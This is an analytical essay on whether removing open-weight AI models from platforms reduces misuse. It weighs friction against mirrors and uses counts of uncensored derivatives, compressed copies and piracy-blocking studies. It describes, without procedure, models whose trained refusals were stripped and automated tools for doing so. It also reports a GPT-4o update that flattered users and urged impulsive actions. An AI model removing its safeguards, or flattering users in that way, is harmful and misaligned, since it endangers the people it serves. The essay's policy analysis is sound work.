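# Whether slowing down low-skill users justifies taking down open-weight AI models

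## What removing an open-weight model can and cannot do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People usually get these models from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, Civitai or Ollama, which stores models for download or runs them for visitors. Sometimes the platform, the developer or a public authority takes down a model it considers too harmful to keep available. This removes one source, but copies of the weights, called mirrors, may stay online under another account, in another format or on another site, and anyone who has already downloaded the model still has it.

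People disagree about whether taking down an open-weight model is worthwhile. Some argue that it reduces misuse because many casual users will not look for another copy. Others argue that it does little to prevent a catastrophe, since anyone capable of causing one will easily find a copy.

### Weights and how people get them

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. The weights are stored on disk as an ordinary file or set of files. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of two models the company released in August 2025. The smaller has 20.9 billion parameters and takes up 12.8 gibibytes, so it fits on a cheap USB stick, and it runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 gibibytes, and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes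 of memory. OpenAI got the files this small by storing most of the numbers at about four bits each, instead of the more common 16 or 32.

Some models need far more hardware than others. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end graphics processors, costing about $200,000 excluding servers. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. A user who lacks the hardware can rent a machine in the cloud or use a website where somebody else runs the model.

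Model weights are distributed in many ways. Llama models were on Meta's own site, Hugging Face, the data-science site Kaggle and with various partners, and Solaiman and colleagues also mention links on social media, QR codes and USB sticks. Their main point is that a model can be available without being accessible. It is available once its weights are out, but accessible only to people with the hardware, skill and instructions to use it. A good interface can supply most of what an unskilled person lacks. A takedown affects accessibility almost exclusively. The weights still exist somewhere, but the download button, instructions and chat window are gone from the place where most people would have looked.

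### Why a developer cannot recall a release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model remotely, so it can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. For example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable", and the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that it tended to validate users' doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

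*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face and which OpenAI could not have reversed. If somebody had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and deleted the old one from its page. But everybody with the old file would still have had a working model, and developers who had built products on it could have chosen whether to update them. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that once the weights were out, determined attackers could retrain the model for harm, and the company would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

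A model on a private machine runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't cut off access or inspect logs of its use. Honest users like open weights for the same reason, because a hospital or a researcher can keep sensitive data on site and rely on the model staying the same from month to month.

Closed models have this advantage only while their weights stay secret. If someone stole a copy, the developer would be in roughly the same position as if it had published the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identified no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

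Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report* rules out any "wholesale rollback of all existing copies". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for advanced open-weight models, says there is no "undo button", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the irreversible spread of weights across borders as a reason for countries to work on the problem together. Because a takedown cannot recover existing copies, the case for it has to rest on how it affects people who do not yet have one.

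### Who removes a model, and what they remove

An early case shows that "removal" can mean anything from disabling the easiest ways to use a model to blocking access completely. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an existing open language model on over 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful board on the forum 4chan, then uploaded the result to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, recount what followed. Visitors could download the model with one click or try it in a "playground" that ran it on the platform's own machines. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive proposed keeping the model up if Kilcher added more warnings and switched off the playground and one-click deployment, which would make it harder for less technical people to use. The staff then decided to block access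 completely, though they had no content policy that fitted the case. Some users objected that a model is only a tool.

The compromise would have removed a service and left the weights up. Blocking access removed both, at least from that site.

Taking down a hosted service is the only kind of removal that completely withdraws a tool from its users, because they never had the weights. This matters most at the last stage of the supply chain for sexual deepfakes that *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes. Developers publish a video model, hosting platforms distribute it, hobbyists modify it and upload the results, and application builders use those to run "undressing" sites that require no skill. If such a site closes, its visitors have nothing left on their machines, but its operator still has the model and can open another site.

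A derivative is a model made by modifying or compressing another one. Many derivatives are harmless, but others exist for abuse. These include uncensored models, whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed so that they answer requests the original would have refused. Casper and colleagues count thousands of uncensored open-weight text models, and Kamachee and colleagues find that derivatives drive misuse for sexual deepfakes more than the original models do. A platform can take down a derivative and keep the original. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face did this with a model marketed for cyberattacks, although many similar ones stayed up.

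If a platform takes down an uncensored derivative but leaves the original model up, a skilled person can make the derivative again, but someone who can only use ready-made tools cannot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and a ready-made uncensored model spares them the need for either. Once it is taken down, they need both again, for as long as no mirror is easy to find. Taking down the original affects every honest user of the model and leaves existing derivatives up, so the platform has to find and remove those separately.

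Several parties can bring about a model's removal. A platform can enforce its own rules, which is the most common route in the cases Gorwa and Veale study. A developer can delete its own upload but has no direct control over other people's. Authorities have mostly acted through platforms and developers. Gorwa and Veale mention outside parties pressing platforms to remove particular models, and Kamachee and colleagues cite an Arkansas law of April 2025 that lets the state's attorney general sue providers or developers of image generators that lacked reasonable safeguards against deepfakes. Private firms can also apply pressure. Civitai was under pressure from payment processors, as well as new regulation, when it banned models of real people in May 2025. A removal order binds only the sites within reach of the party that gives it.

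### The friction argument and the reply

One argument for takedowns is that they add friction, meaning extra time, effort, skill or risk that makes access harder without making it impossible.

1. Many of the people who misuse open-weight models are casual users, who take whatever tool is at hand.
2. Casual users often give up when access becomes harder.
3. A takedown makes access harder.
4. Therefore a takedown reduces the harm that casual users do.

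The reply starts with capable actors, meaning people or organisations with the skill, money and persistence to find, run and adapt a model without a convenient source.

1. Only capable actors can use a model to cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with mass casualties.
2. Capable actors easily find a mirror of a model that a platform has removed.
3. A mirror serves them as well as the removed copy would have.
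4. Therefore a takedown does not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Kamachee and colleagues give the fullest defence of friction, but only for sexual deepfakes. They respond to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's precautions are worth little when another company releases a similar model without any. The worry about mirrors is slightly different, because a mirror is a copy of the same model. They reply that many perpetrators are teenagers with little skill, and that measures against online piracy have changed what people do even though pirated films are still fairly easy to find. They also expect precautions by large platforms to help even if nobody gives up, by keeping abusive tools at the margins instead of making them look normal, and by making it easier for the law to go after people who deliberately get round the precautions.

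One of Kamachee and colleagues' examples gives weaker support for takedowns. LAION-5B, a public set of images that many developers used for training, turned out in December 2023 to contain child sexual abuse material, and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained widely used image models on the original, and people still use those models. Kamachee and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that early choices by major actors persist. That is a good reason for care before a release, but it is closer to a warning against relying on a takedown afterwards.

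Casper and colleagues write that ceasing to serve a model can make it "much less accessible", but that there is still no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Solaiman and colleagues likewise write that taking weights off platforms can limit malicious actors' access, although users keep what they have downloaded. Neither source's remarks include a measurement of how much access falls, so they support the claim that removal reduces access but don't establish by how much.

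The four-step reply is a reconstruction. The closest published version is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grants that removal by a platform is a "significant barrier to many casual malicious users" but adds that motivated actors can still get copies if others have rehosted the model or stored it locally. This covers the claim about mirrors, but only if somebody kept a copy, which might not be the case for a very obscure model. The passage does not include the premise that only capable actors can cause a catastrophe, which the conclusion about catastrophic risk needs.

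The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different harms. Let *c* be the share of some harm that casual users cause, and *g* the share of that casual harm that stops because users give up for good instead of moving to a mirror or an equivalent model. If capable actors carry on as before, a takedown cuts the total harm by a fraction *c* × *g*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 casual users would each make ten abusive images with a model and 20 persistent users would each make a hundred. Casual users would then account for 10,000 of the 12,000 images. If half the casual users give up and every persistent user finds a mirror, the total falls to 7,000, a cut of about 42 per cent. If the harm is instead a weapon that only those 20 people could ever build, *c* is zero, and the takedown does not reduce that harm however many casual users it discourages.

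The cat-out-of-the-bag argument is an objection to *g*, since blocked users can turn to other companies' models. The reply about catastrophe is a claim about *c*, and its weak point is the premise that only capable actors matter. *Beyond the Binary* reports a broad consensus that future models will very probably give significant help to motivated people of average expertise, in fields from the creation of new pathogens to automated cyberattacks. If so, *c* for catastrophe need not stay at zero. The reply also conflates laboratory skill with skill in finding and running a deleted model. A trained microbiologist who has never run a model at home might have very little of the latter.

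## Stating which harm and which users the removal is meant to affect

Casual users cause most of some harms and almost none of others, so nobody can estimate a takedown's effect without first saying which harm it should reduce. Whoever decides should answer four questions in writing before removing a model.

1. How many people would misuse the model through this source?
2. How skilled and how persistent are those people?
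3. What would they use if the model disappeared from this source?
4. How much harm does one successful misuse do?

Together the answers form a threat model, a statement of who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In the simplest case, multiplying these gives the expected damage per year. To use invented figures, if 50 attackers each make four attempts a year, with a 5 per cent chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $2 million a year.

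That total covers everyone who carries out the attack, wherever they got their tools. A takedown can affect only people who would have used the removed copy, and it helps only if what they turn to next is less useful to them. This is why the questions above refer to "this source" and to alternatives.

The question about alternatives follows Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for measuring marginal risk, the risk that open models add compared with older technology, closed models or another reference point. Their framework first identifies the threat, then assesses the risk and defences that would exist without open models, and only then considers evidence that open models make things worse. For a takedown, the right comparison is between the current world and one where the model is gone from one site but every mirror and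 rival model remains. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. For the same reason, taking such a model down would achieve little.

Some of these answers will be very rough. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of attack, and the experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Part of this difference arises because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, can't exceed one. For deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud, Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Download counts don't fill this gap because they don't separate malicious users from honest ones.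 A range such as "between 200 and 5,000 people" is good enough if the decision would be the same at both ends.

### Why skill and persistence differ

Discussions of misuse often rank people on a single scale from "low-skill" to "sophisticated". In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' published safety policies and found that some used labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced" without explaining them. A 2024 policy from Magic, one of the twelve, was much more specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. That description is more useful for judging a takedown because it states how much time the person has.

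Zhang proposes rating attackers separately on six attributes. The two that matter most here are technical sophistication and time horizon, each of which has five levels. People at the lowest level of technical sophistication can only type prompts into an existing interface, people at the second can run a model on their own equipment, and people at the fourth can change the weights. Time horizon is how long someone pursues a harmful goal, and it ranges from less than a day to more than six months.

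Two of Zhang's invented profiles show that these attributes don't always go together. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone for several months, has less than $1,000 and has barely used AI beyond ordinary consumer tools. The other is a group of five criminals who can build software around a model but want to be paid within about a week. The criminals are better with AI, but a slow search for a deleted model would probably put them off sooner. Time horizon is only a rough guide to how soon someone would give up the search, because it covers the whole plan, and a person who plots for months could still abandon one tool after an hour.

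Persistence also varies widely among people with similar aims. Zhang cites data on American terrorism cases between 1980 and 2016, of which 272 had usable timing information. About 5 per cent involved less than a day of planning and a fifth took no more than ten days, while around 2 per cent took over three years. Losing two days to a search would matter to only some of these people. The cases were not about AI, so they don't show how long anyone would look for a model.

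After a model is taken down, an expert may give up looking for it sooner than a novice. A skilled attacker might use the model only to save time, and go back to writing the code by hand when the download link stops working. A person who cannot write code may have no other way of doing what they want, and may keep asking on forums for weeks until somebody sends a link.

A takedown hinders users who don't suspect that another copy of the model exists, can't work out where it is, or won't spend time looking. A mirror is no harder to use than the removed copy was, so skill only becomes an obstacle if the search fails and the user would have to make the model themselves.

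Few people need that skill while ready-made uncensored models are easy to find. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. These groups differ in skill and resources, so anyone using them to judge a takedown has to estimate persistence separately. A teenager whose chat group swaps links might lose nothing when a platform deletes a model, while a competent programmer outside such groups might never find out that a mirror exists.

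### Three threat models

The table gives typical answers for three kinds of harm. They are starting points, and a decision about a particular model needs its own.

| Harm | How many people would misuse the model through this source? | How skilled and persistent are they? | What would they use instead? | How much harm does one success do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Many | Mostly limited skill; many are casual, some are determined | A mirror, a similar derivative or an "undressing" site | Serious harm to the person depicted, from each act |
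| Cyberattacks | Anywhere from a handful to many, depending on the attack | Mixed, from beginners to state teams | Ready-made scripts, paid criminal services or another AI model | From a small loss to the disruption of essential services |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Very few | Persistent; some know the science but little about AI | A mirror, another capable model, scientific literature or expert help | Extreme harm, though success is rare |

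For sexual deepfakes, the number of people misusing a model is a reasonable starting point, but some of them account for more of the harm than others. Someone who downloads a model to run an undressing site is one user of the hosting platform, but thousands of people may make images through that site. It is better to count the images, or at least the site's visitors, than to count the operator as one misuser.

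The cyberattack row is too broad to use as it stands, because it combines harm caused by a few people with harm caused by a great many. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how cybercrime has changed since the 1980s and early 1990s, when a small number of fairly skilled people carried out a few very disruptive attacks. Criminals later began selling attacks as a service, with tools and technical support included, so people with almost no technical skill could take part.

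Hughes and colleagues also studied how criminals use AI, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools because they already had ready-made scripts. People who could already program got more, mostly by using AI to check code and look things up. If that is typical, many beginners would still have the scripts they rely on after a coding model was taken down. The data end in 2025, and the study does not cover organised crime groups or states.

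Murray and colleagues built nine models of different attacks, by attackers ranging from amateurs to states, and found no consistent pattern in who gained more from AI, so one can't assume that it mainly helps the most capable attackers. Most of their estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their practice of estimating each type of attack separately is still worth copying, because "cyberattacks" is too broad to work with as a threat model, unlike "phishing by people who buy ready-made kits."

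Mass-casualty weapons need a similar division. Zhang estimates that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's programme to make the nerve agent sarin cost about $69 million in 2026 prices. Taking down a model would make little difference to a group with that much money, but it might hinder a lone microbiologist with under $1,000. This row should not be limited to trained scientists, either. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out significant help to novices.

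One general-purpose model could appear in all three rows. As Tse and colleagues point out, an open release reaches every type of user at once, with no way to exclude some of them. Whoever decides on removal therefore needs to assess each harm separately, and may find a good case for removal based on one harm but not the other two.

### When the number of people stopped is a good measure

Platforms can sometimes estimate how many people stop using a model after a takedown, so it is tempting to treat a large fall as success. Whether that is right depends on how the harm is divided among users. Assuming that the people who stop do no harm by other means, the relationship is exact:

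share of harm prevented = share of misusers stopped × (average harm per person stopped ÷ average harm per misuser)

When the harm is spread over many acts by many people, the two averages are usually similar and the number of people stopped is a good guide. In the earlier example with 1,000 casual users and 20 persistent ones, 500 of the 1,020 users (49 per cent) gave up, and the number of abusive images fell by 42 per cent.

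When a few people do most of the harm, the share of misusers stopped can be a very misleading measure of the harm prevented. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model built for cyberattacks. 900 of them are experimenting and would each cause $100 of damage, or $90,000 in total. The other 100 are extortionists who lock companies out of their own files, and each would cause $1 million of damage, or $100 million in total. If a takedown stops all the experimenters but every extortionist finds a copy of the model elsewhere, it stops 90 per cent of the misusers but prevents less than 0.1 per cent of the damage.

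A different measure that stopped ten of the extortionists and none of the experimenters would stop only 1 per cent of the misusers but prevent about 10 per cent of the damage.

Mass-casualty attacks are a more extreme case, and a takedown's effect on them is harder to measure. There may be only a handful of people in the world who would try to use a given model for such an attack, and most of them would fail with or without it. There would most likely be no attacks in the year before a takedown or the year after, whether or not the takedown made a difference. It is more useful to ask whether the takedown would have stopped or seriously delayed one of those few people, and the behaviour of thousands of casual users is poor evidence about that.

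### Matching the measure to the reason for removal

People who defend a takedown sometimes justify it by the worst harm the model could do, then judge the takedown's success by how many casual users it stopped. For example, a platform might delete a model because of the danger of a biological attack, and later announce that 95 per cent of the model's former users have not moved to a mirror. Nearly all of those users would be students, hobbyists and curious visitors who were never going to attack anyone, so the figure would be almost the same whether the few dangerous users had given up or found another copy within the hour.

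If the platform was worried about people like Zhang's microbiologist, it could look for better evidence by asking biologists who have never run a model at home to find and run a copy of a harmless model that it had also taken down, and timing them. The test would be small and artificial, since volunteers have less motive than an attacker, but it would involve the right kind of person.

Choosing the measure in advance also helps. Zhang recommends that developers specify the attacker before testing a model, much as medical researchers publish a plan for analysing a trial before they run it. The proposal concerns tests before release, but it suits takedowns just as well. If a platform states beforehand that a removal should reduce the number of new deepfake images made by casual users, it cannot easily claim afterwards that the removal made a pandemic less likely.

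Critics of takedowns can make the reverse mistake of dismissing a removal aimed at common abuse because it would not stop a state. Suppose the platform deletes a model designed to undress people in photographs. An intelligence agency could get another copy in minutes, but the platform did not delete the model to stop intelligence agencies. To answer Kamachee and colleagues' case for friction, a critic would have to show that ordinary users also find another copy easily, or that a small number of determined people make most of the images.

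## Checking which copies survive a removal

Ordinary users can only find another copy if one exists, so anyone considering a takedown should first list what would be left. A blocked user may have as many as seven routes back to the model, or to something that works equally well:

1. The same files under another account on the same platform.
2. A compressed copy, which fits on a cheaper machine.
3. A copy on another hosting platform.
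4. An archive, meaning a copy that somebody keeps online because the original has gone or might go.
5. A private copy, passed on through a chat group, a direct link or a USB stick.
6. A website or app that runs the model for its visitors.
7. A fresh derivative, which somebody makes again from the untouched base model.

Exact copies on the same platform are the easiest to find, because the platform can compute a fingerprint of each file and look for matches. Compression changes the fingerprint, so finding compressed copies depends on names, descriptions and records of which model came from which. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of spotting uncensored models on about 2,400 models whose status was already known. Keyword search labelled 74 per cent correctly, while a method that also followed the links between models and their training data labelled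 99 per cent correctly.

Compression hardly changes what an uncensored model will do. Lin and colleagues tested a small sample in which compressed copies answered 68 per cent of harmful requests and the uncompressed versions answered 72 per cent. For most purposes a compressed copy is as good as the removed model, and it runs on more people's computers.

Copies also spread between platforms. After Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025). Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for 11,598 text models that they had classed as uncensored on Hugging Face, and found 3,826 of them (33 per cent). OpenCSG had 2,473 of these and ModelScope had 1,670, with some models on both. The true share is probably higher, because they searched by original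 author and name and would have missed renamed copies. Two of the five platforms, including OpenCSG, said they would use the findings to improve their services, but this did not commit them to removing any models.

An archived copy of a model can become very popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten most downloaded models among those uploaded to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. Two of the ten are uploads of a 2022 Stable Diffusion image model, and one of those has "archive" in its name.

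Nobody can list every private copy, but researchers can check whether people are offering them. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three criminal forums, and in about a dozen, skilled users told others how to run such models at home. A novice on one of those forums has a way to get such models that no search engine would show.

Hosted services are easier to find. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, and SC Media reported in 2026 on a new service that offers such models through an ordinary browser. Taking a model down elsewhere does not interrupt these services.

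For each copy on the list, it helps to note how a person would find it and whether it runs on an ordinary computer. A copy on the first page of search results matters much more to a low-skill user than ten copies with obscure names.

### What 10a Labs counted

The most recent large count of copies is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The research firm searched for 55 terms associated with uncensored models, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold a model's files). The firm then had GPT-5, a language model, sort the candidates, and it rejected about 30 per cent as false matches.

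Of the 12,360 repositories that remained, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were compressed copies of such models, or about 2.4 compressed copies for every original. The rest were merged models and training datasets.

The number of copies per original varies widely around that average. One account's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that account, the average falls to 1.9, and some originals may have no copies. Anyone deciding about a particular model should count its copies rather than assume it has two or three.

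Different people tend to make the originals and the compressed copies. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published originals and at least 1,011 that had published compressed copies. Only 24 per cent of the accounts that had published originals had also published compressed copies. Copying was far more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52 per cent of all compressed copies, while 61 per cent of the accounts with originals had published only once.

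10a Labs acknowledges that nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand and that the firm did not measure the error rate. When Lin and colleagues used a different language model to classify models from their descriptions, it was right about 85 per cent of the time. GPT-5 is newer and may do better, but the totals are still approximate.

The study also left out ModelScope, private repositories, people's own servers and direct downloads, so it undercounts surviving copies. Lin and colleagues partly fill this gap with the third of models they found on other platforms, but their definition of "uncensored" is broader and includes some base models that never had refusals to remove.

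### What different removals would reach

The originals and compressed copies total 11,635 repositories. The table uses counts from 10a Labs to show how many of these repositories each of four possible removals would take down.

| Removal | Repositories removed | Repositories left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prolific account's originals | 192 | 11,443 | 2% |
| All originals | 3,471 | 8,164 | 30% |
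| Compressed copies from the three largest accounts | 4,205 | 7,430 | 36% |
| All originals and those three accounts' copies | 7,676 | 3,959 | 66% |

Hugging Face would have to act against more than 1,000 accounts to remove every original, and all 8,164 compressed copies would remain. Removing the three accounts' copies would take down more repositories with much less work, but it would leave about 3,960 compressed copies and all the originals.

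One of the three accounts, which had 936 compressed copies, has already disappeared from Hugging Face, after 10a Labs collected its data. Another has published more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which are uncensored copies by the study's count. Removing those copies would be a far narrower step than closing the account.

These percentages are shares of repositories, not of models. Suppose ten models have two compressed copies each, and one account holds ten of the twenty copies. Removing that account's copies would leave every model with a copy elsewhere if the account held one copy of each, but would leave five models with none if it held both copies of those five. 10a Labs does not report how much the three accounts' copies overlap with other people's, so we can't tell from the study how many models would lose their last compressed copy.

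Measured by downloads, a removal aimed at a handful of accounts would reach much further than the repository counts suggest. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) surveyed 8,608 Hugging Face repositories from 1,303 accounts, found by searching for words associated with uncensored models up to September 2025. These repositories had about 43.1 million recorded downloads. Five accounts had 60.6 per cent of those downloads, and twenty had 85.8 per cent. (The abstract attributes the first figure to the top 5 per cent of accounts, or about 65, but the results section makes clear that it means five accounts.)

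It is less clear whether those should be accounts that publish originals or copies. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5 per cent of repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads, and concluded that most people use the full-size versions. If so, removing originals would affect more users than removing copies, the opposite of what the table suggests.

However, the 10.1 per cent is hard to reconcile with another of his results. A single account had 21.5 per cent of all downloads, and 10a Labs lists it as the largest publisher of compressed copies. If most of its repositories are compressed, its compressed copies alone would account for more than 10.1 per cent of downloads. Sokhansanj probably counted any repository without a compression label as full-size.

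Longpre and colleagues had better download records, which counted each user at most once a day for each model. They found that three groups specialising in repackaging models accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of recently uploaded models. That figure covers open models of every kind, most of them harmless, so the share may be different for uncensored ones. A platform can work out the share for a particular model by checking its own download records for the original and each copy.

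Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, let alone to misuse. Sokhansanj notes that someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine may download it again each time, while the operator of a hosted service may download it only once. 10a Labs came a little closer to measuring misuse by examining 1,643 software projects that used uncensored models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. But it only counted projects, most of which could be idle.

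### How quickly new models replace removed ones

Even a complete removal would lose some of its effect as people uploaded new models. By Lin and colleagues' broad definition, the number of uncensored models newly uploaded to Hugging Face rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, most of them compressed copies. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the platform had more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored.

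10a Labs counted originals separately. In the 22 months to October 2025, people published about 89 a month. Then a free program automated the work, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. If Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 originals in one day, did nothing afterwards and deterred nobody, people would publish as many again in about ten months at the newer rate.

The program is probably not the only cause of the increase. It accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month. The other 155 or so a month were still well above the earlier 89, although some of their uploaders may have used the program without mentioning it.

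A one-off purge would therefore achieve little, but continuous removal is more realistic than it sounds from the totals. The 338 originals a month come to about 11 a day. A large platform could review that many by hand if it could pick them out from its other uploads. The 99 per cent accuracy that Lin and colleagues achieved on labelled examples suggests it could find most of them automatically.

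A new model replaces a removed one only if it does what the user wanted. For general requests, almost any uncensored model will work. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. Bigger models were not consistently more compliant than small ones. But someone who depended on a model with unusual specialist training might wait a long time for a replacement.

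Automation has also made it easier to produce a new derivative at home. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a process that can take just a few minutes. The head of an AI security company told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 was enough, though that can only be true of small models.

This weakens the argument that low-skill users cannot replace a removed derivative while the base model stays up. They now only need to know the program exists and be willing to install it. The program's developer told NPR that he was working to keep it available in case platforms took down uncensored models. Automation helps much less in replacing a derivative trained on specialist material, because removing refusals from the base model does not add that training.

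### Whether removing originals reduces availability

10a Labs concludes that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability". It reasons that a model stays online after its first publisher's page disappears, because an original has 2.4 copies on average and other accounts hold many of them. If availability means only that the weights still exist somewhere, this is convincing for any model that has been copied.

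The claim that copies persist is much weaker as a claim about use, because 10a Labs inferred persistence from the number of copies and did not compare the use of any model before and after a removal. It could have done so for the account that disappeared from Hugging Face. The firm writes that the account's 936 compressed copies "continue to persist" elsewhere, but does not say how many of them it found, where they were or whether anyone was downloading them.

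The study's findings about software projects suggest that ease of access matters a great deal. The number of new GitHub projects using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began to speed up in mid-2025, which coincided with improvements to Ollama, a tool that lets people install a model with a single command. The automated program multiplied the supply of originals only months later. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43 per cent of the projects, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appeared in only 14 per cent.

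One family of models accounted for 30 per cent of the projects. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's presence in Ollama's standard catalogue, and only secondarily to how much its creator had published. The firm writes that a model nobody has compressed and mirrored is not, in practical terms, "available at scale to application developers". By that standard, a removal that left only obscure or bulky copies would reduce availability. But when discussing takedowns, the firm treats any surviving copy as enough to keep a model available.

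This supports the friction argument. The developers could have downloaded the files and set them up themselves, but many chose whatever took one command. Casual users are probably no more willing to make the effort. The developers' choices also suggest that removing one popular model from a convenient catalogue could affect more new projects than removing thousands of rarely used repositories from Hugging Face.

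Two trends rising together doesn't prove that one caused the other, though, and interest in local AI models was growing anyway. People who choose the easiest source also won't necessarily give up when it disappears. A developer who now installs a model with one command might spend twenty minutes on a slower method instead.

A platform could test the claim by tracking weekly downloads of every known copy for several months after it removes an original, and comparing them with downloads of similar models it left up. If downloads of the copies rose by about as much as the original had lost, most users had moved to the copies. If they barely changed, users had given up or gone somewhere the platform doesn't track, so it would also need download figures from other platforms. Hugging Face has the records for its own site, and Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work there, have published weekly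 downloads for 851,000 models up to August 2025.

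## Estimating how many casual users give up

Until a platform runs a test like that, estimates of how many casual users give up have to come from attempts to remove other things from the internet. Researchers have measured what users did after internet providers blocked piracy sites, police seized websites that sell cyberattacks, and technology companies tried to force a harassment forum offline. Each time, some users gave up and others moved to another source (displacement).

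### Blocking one piracy site and blocking many

British courts began ordering internet providers to block piracy sites in 2011. A block leaves the site and its files online and only makes them harder to reach, much like a takedown that leaves mirrors up. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds of blocking. In May 2012 the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They blocked 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

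The blocks covered about 98 per cent of the market, which left no unblocked group for comparison. The researchers instead used browsing records from a panel of paid volunteers to check whether people who had often visited the blocked sites changed their habits more than people who had rarely or never visited them. For the 2014 round they had records for 24,620 people. For the two earlier rounds the tracking company released only averages for ten groups of users, so those results are less certain.

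In every round, visits to the blocked sites fell by at least 80 per cent for most users. But after the Pirate Bay block, its users visited other torrent sites, which help people download files from one another, more often. Some also turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get round a block. Their use of paid legal streaming showed no lasting rise. After the 2013 round, affected users visited legal streaming sites about 8 per cent more than they otherwise would have, and after the 2014 round between 7 and 12 per cent more. The records stop three months after each round, so people may have gone back to their old habits later.

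These percentages measure the increase in legal visits, not the share of pirates who gave up. A rise of 7 to 12 per cent was only about 0.16 to 0.25 extra legal visits per affected person per month. Affected people who had not been using legal streaming sites had averaged about 6.5 visits a month to the blocked sites, and the blocks made them only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to take out a subscription. Very few of the lost visits became legal ones, and what happened to the rest is hard to tell. Heavy users of the blocked sites also cut their visits to unblocked piracy sites in 2014, but those visits had already been falling, and the researchers make no claim about the size of the effect.

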